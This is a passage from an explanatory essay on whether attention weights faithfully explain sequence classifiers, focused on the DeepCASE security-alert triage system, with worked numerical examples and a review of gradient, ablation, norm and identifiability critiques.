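# Do attention weights correctly explain sequence classifiers, and can expert raters check them?

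## Sequence classifiers, attention weights and what an explanation claims

A sequence classifier is a computer model that reads a series of events in order and assigns a label. The events may be the words of a film review or the alerts from a company's network, and the label may be "positive" or "malicious". Many of these models compute attention weights, which divide a total of 1 among the positions in the series, and developers often show users these weights as the reason for the label. Researchers have disputed that practice since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. But Mondal and Jagtap (2026) report in *In Transformer We Trust?* that people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models.

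A security analyst might see an alert for "beaconing activity", meaning that one of the company's machines keeps contacting an outside server at intervals. A classifier has labelled the alert malicious and listed earlier events on the same machine, each with a percentage: access to a recently registered domain (62.64%), an unusual data upload (32.29%) and a query about trust relationships inside the company's network (1.21%). *DeepCASE*, by van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, reports these percentages from a real system as the average attention weights for a group of similar alerts. The domain access received nearly two thirds of the available weight. But the analyst wants to know why the alert is malicious, and the weights explain that only if they measure more than how the model distributed its attention.

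The analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that examines an organisation's security alerts and escalates real incidents. Many of these alerts come from programs such as Suricata, which compares network traffic with a set of rules and raises an alert at each match. Analysts then look at related events and other context to decide whether an incident has occurred (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025, *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*). False alarms account for a large part of the work. Van Ede and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by the network company Cisco in which 41% of 3,540 organisations received more than 10,000 alerts a day. Staff investigated only about half of the alerts, and about a quarter of the alerts they investigated were attacks.

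This is why software that filters alerts is appealing, and why people also want reasons for its decisions. A filter that wrongly discards an alert may hide an attack, so the people responsible want to see why it kept one series of events and dropped another. Analysts also use the reason to decide where to look next, so a wrong reason can lead them to spend hours investigating the wrong domain.

### How the model reads a series

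The model first turns each event into a vector, a list of numbers. A recurrent network then takes the vectors one at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. At step t it computes h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}), where x_t is the current event's vector, h_{t−1} is the summary so far and f is a function the network learns in training. Some models run a second network backwards over the series and join the two summaries at each position. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, did this so that the vector for each word would cover the words after it as well as those before it. The joined vector at position four therefore summarises the whole series, with emphasis on event four and those near it, rather than event four alone.

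*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced transformers, which drop the running summary. Each layer computes a new vector for every position as a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions. The original encoder (the part that reads the input) had six layers, each with eight separate sets of weights, or "heads". One input thus produces 48 sets of weights for every position, and it isn't obvious which of them a user should see. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they pointed to heads whose behaviour seemed to follow sentence structure. But as Mondal and Jagtap explain, the weights grow more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular inputs.

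### Attention, step by step

The simplest attention classifier has one set of weights. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, set out the usual form. An encoder, recurrent or otherwise, produces one vector h_j for each position j. The model compares each h_j with a vector it has learned in training and so obtains a score e_j, which can be any number, positive or negative. It then applies the softmax function:

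α_j = exp(e_j) / (exp(e_1) + exp(e_2) + … + exp(e_n))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results, the attention weights α_j, sum to 1. The model then multiplies each vector by its weight and adds the products to get c = α_1h_1 + … + α_nh_n. The output layer receives only c and turns it into a probability for each label.

Here is an invented case with three events and vectors of two numbers each.

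| Event | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently registered domain | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| Unusual data upload | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| Check for a software update | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The weighted sum is c = (0.665 + 0.090, 0.245 + 0.090) = (0.755, 0.335).

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three weights. The weights sum to 1 whatever the series contains, even if the context has no bearing on the alert. The analyst's 62.64% is therefore a share of a fixed total and does not measure how much the context as a whole mattered.

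Researchers have read attention weights as measures of importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance of the annotation", where "annotation" is their word for the vector at a position. Later in the same paper, they read the weights as showing which positions in the source sentence the model treated as more important. Because each vector already mixes in information from its neighbours, moving from the importance of a vector to the importance of a word needs a separate argument.

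### Three claims in one sentence

An explanation vector is a list of relevance scores, one per event or event type. The term goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), which used it only for the gradient described below. In the broader sense, a human can produce one too. Teuwen and colleagues, for example, had an expert rate each earlier event's relevance to an alert between 0 and 1. An attribution method computes such a vector by giving each input a share of responsibility for the output. Attention weights fit the format, but they are never negative, so they cannot mark an event that counted against the label.

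Whoever produces it, a high score invites the sentence "this event explains the decision", and that sentence can make three different claims.

An explanation that singles out an event can be a claim about the model, that the output would have been different if the event had been absent or changed. Experiments on the model can test this. It can also be a claim about expert opinion, that a competent analyst who saw the same events would give this one as a reason. Asking analysts can test that. Or it can be a claim about the incident itself, that the event belongs to the chain of actions that made up the attack. Testing this requires a forensic investigation, or an attack that somebody staged and recorded.

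An example from van Ede and colleagues shows what the claim about the incident involves. An attacker sends a phishing email with a link, the victim's machine downloads a disguised program, and the program starts to contact its controller. Detectors may raise four events: a visit to a recently registered domain, a download with a self-signed certificate (one not vouched for by an outside authority), a packed executable (a compressed program) and beaconing (the contact with the controller). Here the attack caused all four, but each kind of event can also have an innocent cause, such as a start-up's new website or an application that checks for updates.

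One of these claims can be true of an event while another is false. An analyst might reasonably name the new domain as grounds for suspicion even if it was a start-up's website and caused no incident. The classifier may also have learned a spurious correlation from its training data. Teuwen and colleagues warn that these can arise when researchers mix malicious and benign traffic from different origins. Suppose every recorded attack came from a laboratory machine that also ran an unusual printer service. A model could learn to classify a series as malicious because of the printer events. Those events would then change the output, though no analyst would name them and they played no part in any attack.

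### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, name two of the relevant properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which corresponds to the claim about the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which corresponds to the claim about expert opinion. Neither term covers the real cause of the incident, a reasonable omission in work on language, where inputs such as film reviews seldom involve an incident with a cause to identify.

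An explanation can have either property without the other. In the printer case, a list headed by printer events would be faithful but look absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the reverse case, in which a separate component learns from human-written justifications and then writes its own. Its output will sound right, but nothing makes it reflect how the model reached the decision. They also imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because the nicer-looking highlights would show them when to trust the answer, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. To illustrate the harm, they give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction of reoffending and mistakes a persuasive explanation for the model's actual grounds.

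They conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Expert raters measure plausibility instead. Their agreement with an explanation may be some indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a very accurate model has probably learned the experts' reasons. But this assumes that the accuracy came from the right reasons, and the printer model would also be accurate for as long as the attacks kept coming from the same machine.

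Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that calling a method "inherently interpretable", as some researchers had called attention, is a claim that needs the same testing as any other. They say faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, perhaps high for some tasks or inputs and low for others, because any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

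They also state, without endorsing it, the assumption behind every explanation that gives one number per input, which is that the inputs contribute independently of one another. This assumption fits security alerts poorly. In the phishing example, the four events are suspicious together but innocuous one at a time, and no division of 100% among them can show that.

### Gradients and ablation as yardsticks

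Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning process directly, so they test whether attention weights are faithful by comparing them with another measure. One common choice is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes very slightly. In the version of Baehrens and colleagues, the sign of each entry shows whether raising that input would raise or lower the probability of the label, and the size shows how strongly. An event is either present or absent, so in practice researchers take the gradient with respect to the numbers that encode it. The gradient can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At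 x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire change. A classifier's output is often similarly flat when it is nearly certain of its label, so the gradient can fail on the most confident decisions. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input. In this example it gives x the full credit of 1, but someone has to choose the baseline. Some refinements of the gradient also fail to reflect what the model has learned. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts a test on image classifiers in which only two of the gradient-type methods fully passed. The others produced much the same picture even for a network with random weights or one trained on random labels.

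Ablation directly tests the claim about the model. The researcher removes or neutralises an event, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. Doing this for each event in turn yields an explanation vector. To test an existing ranking, the researcher deletes the top events and expects the decision to change, or deletes the bottom ones and expects it to stay the same. Chrysostomou and Aletras measure how often the decision flips when the top word is removed, and what fraction of the words must be removed before it flips. However, Sundararajan and colleagues note that the score may drop simply because the network saw nothing like the altered input in training, in which case the drop reflects the unfamiliarity of the input as well as the importance of the deleted event. Interactions between events also distort the result. If two events carry the same evidence, deleting either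 one changes nothing and both score zero, while in the phishing case deleting any one of the four might clear the machine, so each scores as if the decision depended on it alone. In an attention model, a deletion also shifts weight onto the remaining events. Removing the recently registered domain from the three-event example raises the weight on the data upload from 0.245 to 0.731, even if the upload's score and vector stay the same.

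## How DeepCASE turns attention weights into an explanation of an alert

The beaconing percentages come from DeepCASE, a program that groups similar security alerts so an analyst can judge many at once. Van Ede and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022. DeepCASE uses the attention weights to group the alerts and to explain the result.

For van Ede and colleagues, an event is relevant if an attack triggered it, not if a harmless program set it off by accident. But the network that computes the attention weights learns to predict the next event on a machine, and it is trained without labels showing which events belong to an attack. High weights will identify the attack's events only if those are also the events that help predict the next one.

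### From ten events to ten weights

For each event it has to judge, DeepCASE collects a context of up to ten preceding events from the same machine, going back at most one day. A machine usually runs many programs at once, so the context may mix traces of an attack with false alarms from ordinary software. DeepCASE uses attention weights to separate them. If there are fewer than ten preceding events, it fills the empty positions with a placeholder, "NO CONTEXT". Van Ede and colleagues tried several context lengths and found that going beyond five events hardly improved the predictions.

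Each event becomes a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per event type, where the entry for the event's own type is 1 and the rest are 0. The vector records only the type, so visits to two different recently registered domains have identical vectors. The main dataset, Lastline, has 10.5 million events of 291 types from 20 organisations over five months. It shares its name with a security company where three of the authors worked.

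An encoder reads these vectors in order and produces a summary of 128 numbers. The encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that updates its summary after each event, using learned gates to control how much of the old summary it keeps. An attention decoder converts the final summary into ten scores, one per position, and applies the softmax to turn them into attention weights. An event decoder then uses the weights and the one-hot vectors to predict the event that followed.

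Unlike the simple attention classifier described earlier, DeepCASE computes all ten scores from one summary of the whole context and applies the weights directly to the one-hot vectors, which contain no information about neighbouring events. The attention decoder also receives no information about the event being judged, so a given context gets the same ten weights whichever event follows it.

The event decoder begins with a weighted sum:

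s = α_1x_1 + α_2x_2 + … + α_10x_10

Here α_i is the attention weight at position i and x_i is the one-hot vector there. DeepCASE's *Source code for context_builder.decoders* gives the remaining steps, which amount to

p = softmax(V · ReLU(W · s + b) + d)

where the network learns W, V, b and d in training, and p contains a probability for each event type. Because each x_i has a single 1, each entry of s is just the sum of the weights at all positions holding that type of event. This is the total attention per event. The decoder receives no other information about the context, so s completely determines its prediction.

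Training adjusts all three parts to give the event that occurred a high probability. Van Ede and colleagues set the target at 0.9 for that event and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other types according to their frequency, which discourages overconfident predictions. After training on the first 20% of the Lastline data, the network predicted the next event correctly in 98.06% of the remaining cases. On HDFS, a dataset of 11.2 million log entries from more than 200 Amazon servers, accuracy was 90.64%.

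The contexts contain information about the next event, but that information may have nothing to do with an attack. If a backup program sets off the same two false alarms every night, the first reliably predicts the second and could receive most of the weight. In their slides, van Ede and colleagues describe the highlighted events more cautiously than in the paper, as "likely correlated with the prediction".

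### Adding up the weights

Van Ede and colleagues list the ten context events in one real series with their weights. The table below groups the events by type and totals the weights for each type. The last column shows what the totals would be if every position had the same weight, 0.1.

| Event type | Attention weights | Total attention | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaconing activity | 0.2564, 0.3336, 0.3769 | 0.967 | 0.3 |
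| Login to cryptocurrency mining pool | 0.0048, 0.0048, 0.0047, 0.0047 | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| BitTorrent | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| FlyStudio | 0.0048 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| BitCoinMiner | 0.0043 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

The three beaconing events together have 0.967 of the attention, the four mining-pool logins have 0.019, and the other three events have 0.014. The split among the three beaconing events doesn't affect the prediction, because the decoder receives only their total.

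DeepCASE compares two series by the L1 distance between their attention totals, which is the sum of the absolute differences for each event type. The totals in each series sum to 1, so the distance runs from 0 (the same totals) to 2 (no event type in common). Half the distance is the share of attention that would have to move between event types to make the totals match. DeepCASE counts two series as neighbours if their distance is at most 0.1, which means at most 5% of the attention would have to move.

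The series in the table is a neighbour of one whose context contains only beaconing. Their totals differ by 0.033 on beaconing and by another 0.033 on everything else, which gives a distance of 0.066. With equal weights the distance would be 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the two would be too far apart to be neighbours. DeepCASE therefore puts the series in a beaconing cluster, whereas equal weights would put it in one that covers both beaconing and cryptocurrency. The other seven events hardly affect the grouping, because any seven events could replace them and the series would still be a neighbour of pure beaconing, as long as beaconing kept its total of 0.967.

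Whether this is a good explanation depends on what the analyst wants to know. Van Ede and colleagues do not name the event being explained in this example. If it was another beaconing alert, the earlier ones may have received high weights only because a machine that beacons tends to keep beaconing. An analyst might be more interested in the four mining-pool logins and the BitCoinMiner detection, which suggest that someone is using the company's machine to mine cryptocurrency. These five events together received 2.3% of the attention, but that is weak evidence about whether they belong to an incident, because the network was not trained to find incidents.

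The totals also omit the order of events. The four events in the phishing example form a chain, and an analyst reconstructing the attack needs their sequence. Hoogendijk (2024), in *Enhancing Explainability in Alert Triaging for Improved Security Event Analysis*, tried to add such a reconstruction to DeepCASE. The method assigned events to the phases of an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and then used DeepCASE to find the most probable path through them. It did not reliably find attack paths.

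### The attention query

Sometimes the network predicts the wrong event, and its attention weights then belong to that wrong prediction. Van Ede and colleagues accept that an analyst who interpreted these weights would reach the wrong conclusion. Sending all such series to an analyst would have lost much of the saving in work, so they introduced the attention query. It uses the event that actually happened, which the program already has on record, to answer, in their words, "which attention distribution would have resulted in the correct prediction?"

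The query keeps the event decoder's learned parameters fixed and adjusts the ten attention weights. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the event that occurred, moves the weights in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats this 100 times. If the probability then reaches 0.2, DeepCASE uses the new weights to group the series. Otherwise, the series goes to an analyst.

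Consider an invented example with two types of context event. Let a be the total attention on a visit to a recently registered domain, and 1 − a the total on a check for software updates. Suppose the decoder predicts beaconing with probability 1/(1 + exp(4 − 6a)). If the network originally sets a to 0.2, this probability is 0.06, too low to accept. The query raises a towards 1, where the probability is 0.88. The analyst then sees nearly all the attention on the domain visit, although the network originally gave it only a fifth.

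So the weights on the screen may differ from those of the forward pass, the ordinary run in which the network reads the context and makes its prediction. In DeepCASE's *Source code for context_builder.context_builder*, the search starts from the forward-pass weights, but after the first step it treats them as scores and applies another softmax, which flattens them. If a series had all its attention on one of ten events, that event's weight would fall to about 0.23 and each of the others would rise to about 0.085, ignoring the small change from the first step. Nothing in the search is designed to keep the weights close to the original ones. The published program keeps the new weights if they raise the probability of the actual event, however slightly, and otherwise goes back to the original weights.

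DeepCASE runs the query on every series before grouping them, including those that the network had predicted correctly. DeepCASE's documentation page *Overview* confirms that the vectors for clustering come from the query. Van Ede and colleagues do not report how much the query typically changed the weights, or whether the weights in the beaconing and mining example come from before or after it.

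This makes faithfulness harder to assess. Forward-pass weights record something the network did in making its prediction, and researchers can test how much they mattered. Weights from the query describe a hypothetical case for the decoder, and the attention decoder may never have produced anything like them. But DeepCASE does use them to group the series, so they are the right weights to show when explaining the grouping. Evaluators therefore have to decide first whether they are testing DeepCASE's explanations of the prediction or of the grouping.

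Van Ede and colleagues present the query as an improvement in explainability and measure it by the share of events that reach a probability of 0.2. The query raised this share from 86.11% to 92.21% on the Lastline data and from 94.66% to 99.24% on HDFS. This means DeepCASE can process more series without help, but it is weak evidence about the explanations. The search maximises the same probability that the test checks, and the program discards any result that lowers it, so the share could not have fallen. The threshold is also lenient, because an event with a probability of 0.2 need not be the decoder's leading prediction. Another type of event could have a probability of up to 0.8.

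### From a cluster to a label

DeepCASE forms clusters with DBSCAN, a standard method that starts from a series with enough close neighbours, adds those neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. A cluster needs at least five series. DeepCASE runs DBSCAN separately for each type of event being judged, so a beaconing alert never shares a cluster with a port scan. Van Ede and colleagues obtained 1,642 clusters from the first month of Lastline data, which contained about 2 million events.

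An analyst then takes a few series from each cluster, investigates them like ordinary alerts and gives the cluster a risk level. When a new alert arrives, DeepCASE looks for the nearest known series whose event under judgement has the same type. If that series is at most 0.1 away, DeepCASE gives the alert that series' label. DeepCASE returns a code instead of a label if the network was not confident enough, the event type did not occur in training, or the nearest cluster was too far away.

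Calling an alert malicious therefore means that it resembles a known group of alerts and that an analyst judged that group to be malicious. The totals explain the resemblance directly and completely, because the program uses only these numbers and the type of the event being judged. This makes the explanation easier to check than most explanations of neural networks. If the total for beaconing fell from 0.967 to 0.5, anyone could recalculate the distances and see that the series no longer belonged with pure beaconing.

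The attention weights do not explain why the analyst called the group malicious. The analyst may have looked up the domain, opened the downloaded file or telephoned the machine's owner, and none of this appears in the totals. In the evaluation by van Ede and colleagues, the weights could not have been the analysts' reason, because the risk levels came from the Lastline data, where security staff had already confirmed the attacks. The researchers used these risk levels to simulate an analyst who labels clusters.

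Readers need their own security knowledge to interpret the cluster descriptions in the same paper. An "unusual user agent string" means that a program has identified itself to a website in an unfamiliar way, which may be a sign of malware or just of new software. This event occurred 4,600 times, and DeepCASE divided the occurrences into 19 clusters. In one benign cluster, the average attention was 42.70% on an unusual JA3 fingerprint (an unfamiliar way of setting up an encrypted connection) and 47.95% on "NO CONTEXT". In one malicious cluster, 43.93% was on an unknown crypto miner and 20.84% on "NO CONTEXT". This contrast is informative only because the reader already knows that a crypto miner is worse than an unusual fingerprint.

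The placeholder's share is also a problem because nearly half of the explanation in the benign cluster refers to positions where nothing happened. Van Ede and colleagues reasonably read this share as a sign that there is no other evidence of an attack. But an empty context can also mislead the classifier. The first detection of a backdoor program called Bladabindi had no prior events, and DeepCASE gave it INFO, the lowest of the five risk levels.

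Resemblance to a cluster is a weaker guide to an alert's risk when the cluster contains more than one risk level. Of the 1,642 clusters, 238 (14.5%) were mixed, and they contained about a third of all the clustered series. The safe course, which Teuwen and colleagues describe and DeepCASE applies by default, is to give the whole cluster the highest risk level found in it. An alert can then be labeled high-risk because of another series in its cluster, and its totals will look much like that series' totals.

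This drawback is visible in the results for the later months, when DeepCASE labelled new series automatically. It assigned the level HIGH, the second highest, to about 150,600 series. According to van Ede and colleagues' table of errors, 132,381 of these were in fact INFO and only 3,419 were HIGH. Mixed clusters are a likely cause. The top level, ATTACK, was far more reliable, with 12,870 of 13,847 labels correct. Van Ede and colleagues prefer such errors to missed attacks, and DeepCASE underestimated the risk of only 47 of some 6.1 million series. But an analyst who opened one of the 132,381 series wrongly labelled HIGH would have seen a list of percentages, just as for a correctly labelled one.

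### Attention compared with equal weights

If the weights contain useful information, DeepCASE should work better with them than without. Van Ede and colleagues tested this by removing the network and giving every context event the same weight, while keeping the clustering method. They measured coverage, the share of series that the program could place in a cluster.

| Test | DeepCASE's attention | Equal weights |
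|---|---|---|
| Lastline, first month: coverage | 94.46% | 97.96% |
| Lastline, later months: automatic coverage | 86.72% | 80.59% |
| Lastline, later months: accuracy on covered series | 91.47% | 91.25% |
| HDFS, training data: coverage | 96.39% | 99.01% |
| HDFS, test data: automatic coverage | 96.43% | 98.82% |

The later months of Lastline data are the best evidence for attention. DeepCASE matched 86.72% of new series to known clusters, against 80.59% with equal weights, and its labels were about as accurate. The beaconing example suggests that more series match because, when most of the attention is on a few events, series that differ only in the other events count as neighbours. Any method that ignored part of the context might match more series, but one that ignored the wrong part would probably have lost accuracy. So the weights seem to separate useful context from noise, at least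 on these data.

Van Ede and colleagues say that attention roughly halves the analysts' workload compared with equal weights. This appears to compare the 9.47% of work left over by DeepCASE with the 19.41% left over by equal weights. But only the DeepCASE figure includes a second round, in which analysts labelled new clusters among the unmatched series. With automatic matching alone, DeepCASE leaves 13.28%, which is about a third less than equal weights leave.

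Equal weights covered more series than attention in the other coverage tests. In the first month, this was probably partly due to the confidence threshold. Of the series that DeepCASE failed to cluster, 95.70% had not reached a probability of 0.2, whereas equal weights use no network and so have no prediction to reject. On the HDFS test data, equal weights covered 98.82% of series and attention covered 96.43%. The HDFS data contain no risk levels, so van Ede and colleagues could not check whether the additional matches were correct.

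The HDFS result matters more than its small size suggests, because other researchers can repeat it. According to DeepCASE's dataset notes, the Lastline data came under a confidentiality agreement and are not available to others. The case for attention over equal weights therefore depends on one private dataset, while the result on the public one favors equal weights.

### The reply to critics of attention

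Van Ede and colleagues briefly address the dispute that Jain and Wallace started. As they understand the main criticism, the weights in models such as BERT, a language transformer, apply to complex combinations of the inputs, so a weight does not correspond to any single input. DeepCASE avoids this by multiplying each weight directly by the vector of one event, so the fourth weight applies only to the fourth event.

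That deals with the problem of mixed vectors, but it doesn't establish that a weight equals the event's contribution to the prediction. They add that the totals led to accurate matching and filtering of series. But accurate matching requires only that series with similar totals tend to deserve similar labels. This could be true even if the totals mostly reflected harmless habits of the machines the attackers happened to choose.

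Neither argument relies on anyone's opinion of an actual explanation. The cluster descriptions show how an analyst could reason about a risk level, but van Ede and colleagues did not ask analysts whether the highlighted events were the right ones. Teuwen and colleagues later compared DeepCASE's explanations with an expert's ratings, and they say nobody had previously evaluated whether the explanations were correct.

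## Why an attention weight can differ from an event's contribution

In simplified form, the last steps of an attention classifier are

output = f(α_1v_1 + α_2v_2 + … + α_nv_n)

where α_i is the attention weight at position i, v_i is the vector there (its value vector) and f is everything the model does afterwards. How much an event contributes depends on all three. A large weight on a vector near zero adds almost nothing to the sum, and f may ignore part of the sum or count it against the label.

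In the simplest case, each event's effect is a fixed number, and the score is the sum of each event's weight times its effect. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Weight | Effect | Weight × effect | Score if the event is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

The score is 0.48, and B contributes five times as much to it as A does, with a quarter of A's weight. If A is deleted, the softmax gives all the weight to B and the score rises to 2.0. So A received 80% of the attention and made a small positive contribution, but its presence lowered the score by taking weight from B.

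If an event has attention weight α_i and effect u_i, and the original score is S, deleting the event lowers the score by α_i(u_i − S)/(1 − α_i). S is the weighted average of the effects, so deleting an event with a below-average effect raises the score, however large its weight.

Replacing A with a neutral event gives a different answer. If the replacement has an effect of zero and keeps A's weight, the score falls to 0.40. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs and conclude that none is free of assumptions about such choices. The contributions in the table also depend on an assumption of this kind. Adding 1 to both effects and subtracting 1 from the final score leaves the model's output unchanged for every possible set of weights. But weight times effect becomes 0.88 for A and 0.60 for B, so A now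 leads. The product is meaningful only if an effect of zero corresponds to something real, such as an event that carries no information about the label.

The function f can also hide a contribution. Suppose the output is max(0, score − 1). At a score of 0.48, the output is 0. A small change to either event leaves it at 0, but deleting A raises it to 1.

### How much the vectors vary in practice

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of each attention head in BERT as a sum of weights times transformed vectors. They then compared each weight with the length (norm) of the weighted vector. A position whose transformed vector is very short adds little to the sum, even if its weight is high.

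On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average. Differences of that size could make the event with the lower weight contribute more when two weights are similar, but not when they differ tenfold. The lengths varied much more in some heads, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable one.

The variation also followed a pattern. BERT's input includes a separator token that marks the end of each passage and often receives very high weights. Its vectors were short where its weights were high (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. Earlier researchers had suspected that a head puts its weight on the separator when no other token has useful information, and the short vectors explain how this could work. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. But common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, while attention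 weights had almost no relation to word frequency. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly through the vectors. A security model could reduce the contribution of a noisy type of alert in the same way, and its attention weights would not show it.

Norms improve on weights, but they measure only a vector's length, not its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, or point in a direction that has no effect on the output layer's result. Norms also measure an event's share in the output of one head rather than its contribution to the label.

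Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, carry the analysis through to the label for a small text classifier. It has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear output layer. With one head, and in the notation used above, their formula for the gradient at position t becomes

α_t · (m + (u_t − S) · r)

where m and r are vectors that are the same for every position. The first term is the result of changing the event while the weights stay fixed. The second arises because changing the event also changes its weight at the expense of the others, and it contains the same difference, u_t − S, as the deletion rule. The whole expression is proportional to α_t, so an event with almost no weight has almost no gradient. This explains why weights and gradients often correlate to some degree. But the part in brackets can be large, small or negative,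 and the weight gives no information about it.

They also analyse LIME, a method that removes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. For a single head, the LIME score of a word is approximately

1.5 × (α_t · u_t − α′_t · u′_t)

where the primes refer to the placeholder that replaces a removed word. LIME therefore measures roughly weight times effect, compared with a definite reference. If the output layer cancels a word's vector, so that u_t = 0, the word's weight drops out of the formula entirely.

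In one film review, every method Lopardo and colleagues tried marked "questionable" as significant, but only LIME and one version of the gradient showed that it counted against a positive label. Attention weights could not show this because they are never negative. Attention also ranked "popular" highest, which no other method did.

The LIME result assumes a long text with no repeated words. It held up well on reviews with repeats, but a series of ten alerts with three beaconing events and four mining-pool logins is both short and highly repetitive. The gradient formula is exact only for a single-layer model. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that these methods take the output layer into account and attention weights do not. A method that accounts for the output layer can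 still be unfaithful for other reasons, such as a poor choice of placeholder.

### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three events have effects of 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give a score of 2, and so do the weights (0, 1, 0). Someone reading the weights as an explanation would attribute the score to the first and third events in one case and to only the second in the other. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) also give 2. Moving weight from the middle event to the other two in equal parts never changes the score.

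Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that the same thing happens inside a transformer. Each value vector in a BERT attention head has 64 numbers. If the input has more than 64 positions, some of the vectors must be linear combinations of others, so some changes to the weights cancel out in the sum. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes at most one independent direction of change. The softmax makes every weight positive, and a small enough change keeps them all positive. An input of 128 tokens therefore has at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The invented example has three events and one number per event, which leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 such direction.

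Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no influence on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from them as inputs grew longer. It also lacked the high weights on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by a different method.

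In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out a gap in the proof. A transformer computes its weights by comparing vectors called queries and keys, and the size of these vectors limits which sets of weights it can produce. It may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues construct. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are closer to unique than the proof suggested, but still not reliably unique.

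In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention by projecting the weights onto a set that contains only one weight vector for each output. They call the result efficient attention and argue that its weights are always non-negative and sum to 1. In the three-event example, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The result is unique, but it gives the second event a third of the credit even when its original weight was 0. The projection can also produce negative weights, contrary to their claim. In the same example, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

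Naim and Asher offer a better interpretation of non-uniqueness, which is that several sets of weights could each indicate a good reason for the same label. A film review, for example, may contain several passages that are each sufficient for a favourable label. A series of alerts may also contain several sufficient clues. An analyst who sees one of them has learned something true, but would be wrong to infer that the others did not matter.

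A trained model computes one particular set of attention weights for a given input, so the weights are not arbitrary even though they are not unique. But the proof means we cannot infer that the output required those weights. Experiments are needed to show how different the alternatives can be in trained models.

### Vectors that mix several events

In a recurrent classifier, the vector at an event's position also carries information about neighbouring events, and in a transformer this mixing increases with every layer. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. A weight of 0.6 on position four in the last layer is therefore mostly a weight on information from other words. The position is still a meaningful label, because the word at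 a given position remained the largest single contributor to its vector in about 70% of cases, and a simple linear map could recover the original word 93% of the time.

Attention rollout is a common way to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. A transformer layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already at each position, so rollout first averages the layer's weights with a matrix that leaves every position as it was:

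A = 0.5 × (attention weights, averaged over the heads) + 0.5 × (identity matrix)

It then multiplies these matrices, from the last layer back to the first. Each entry of the product is the sum of the values of all paths from an input event to a final position, where a path's value is the product of the weights along it.

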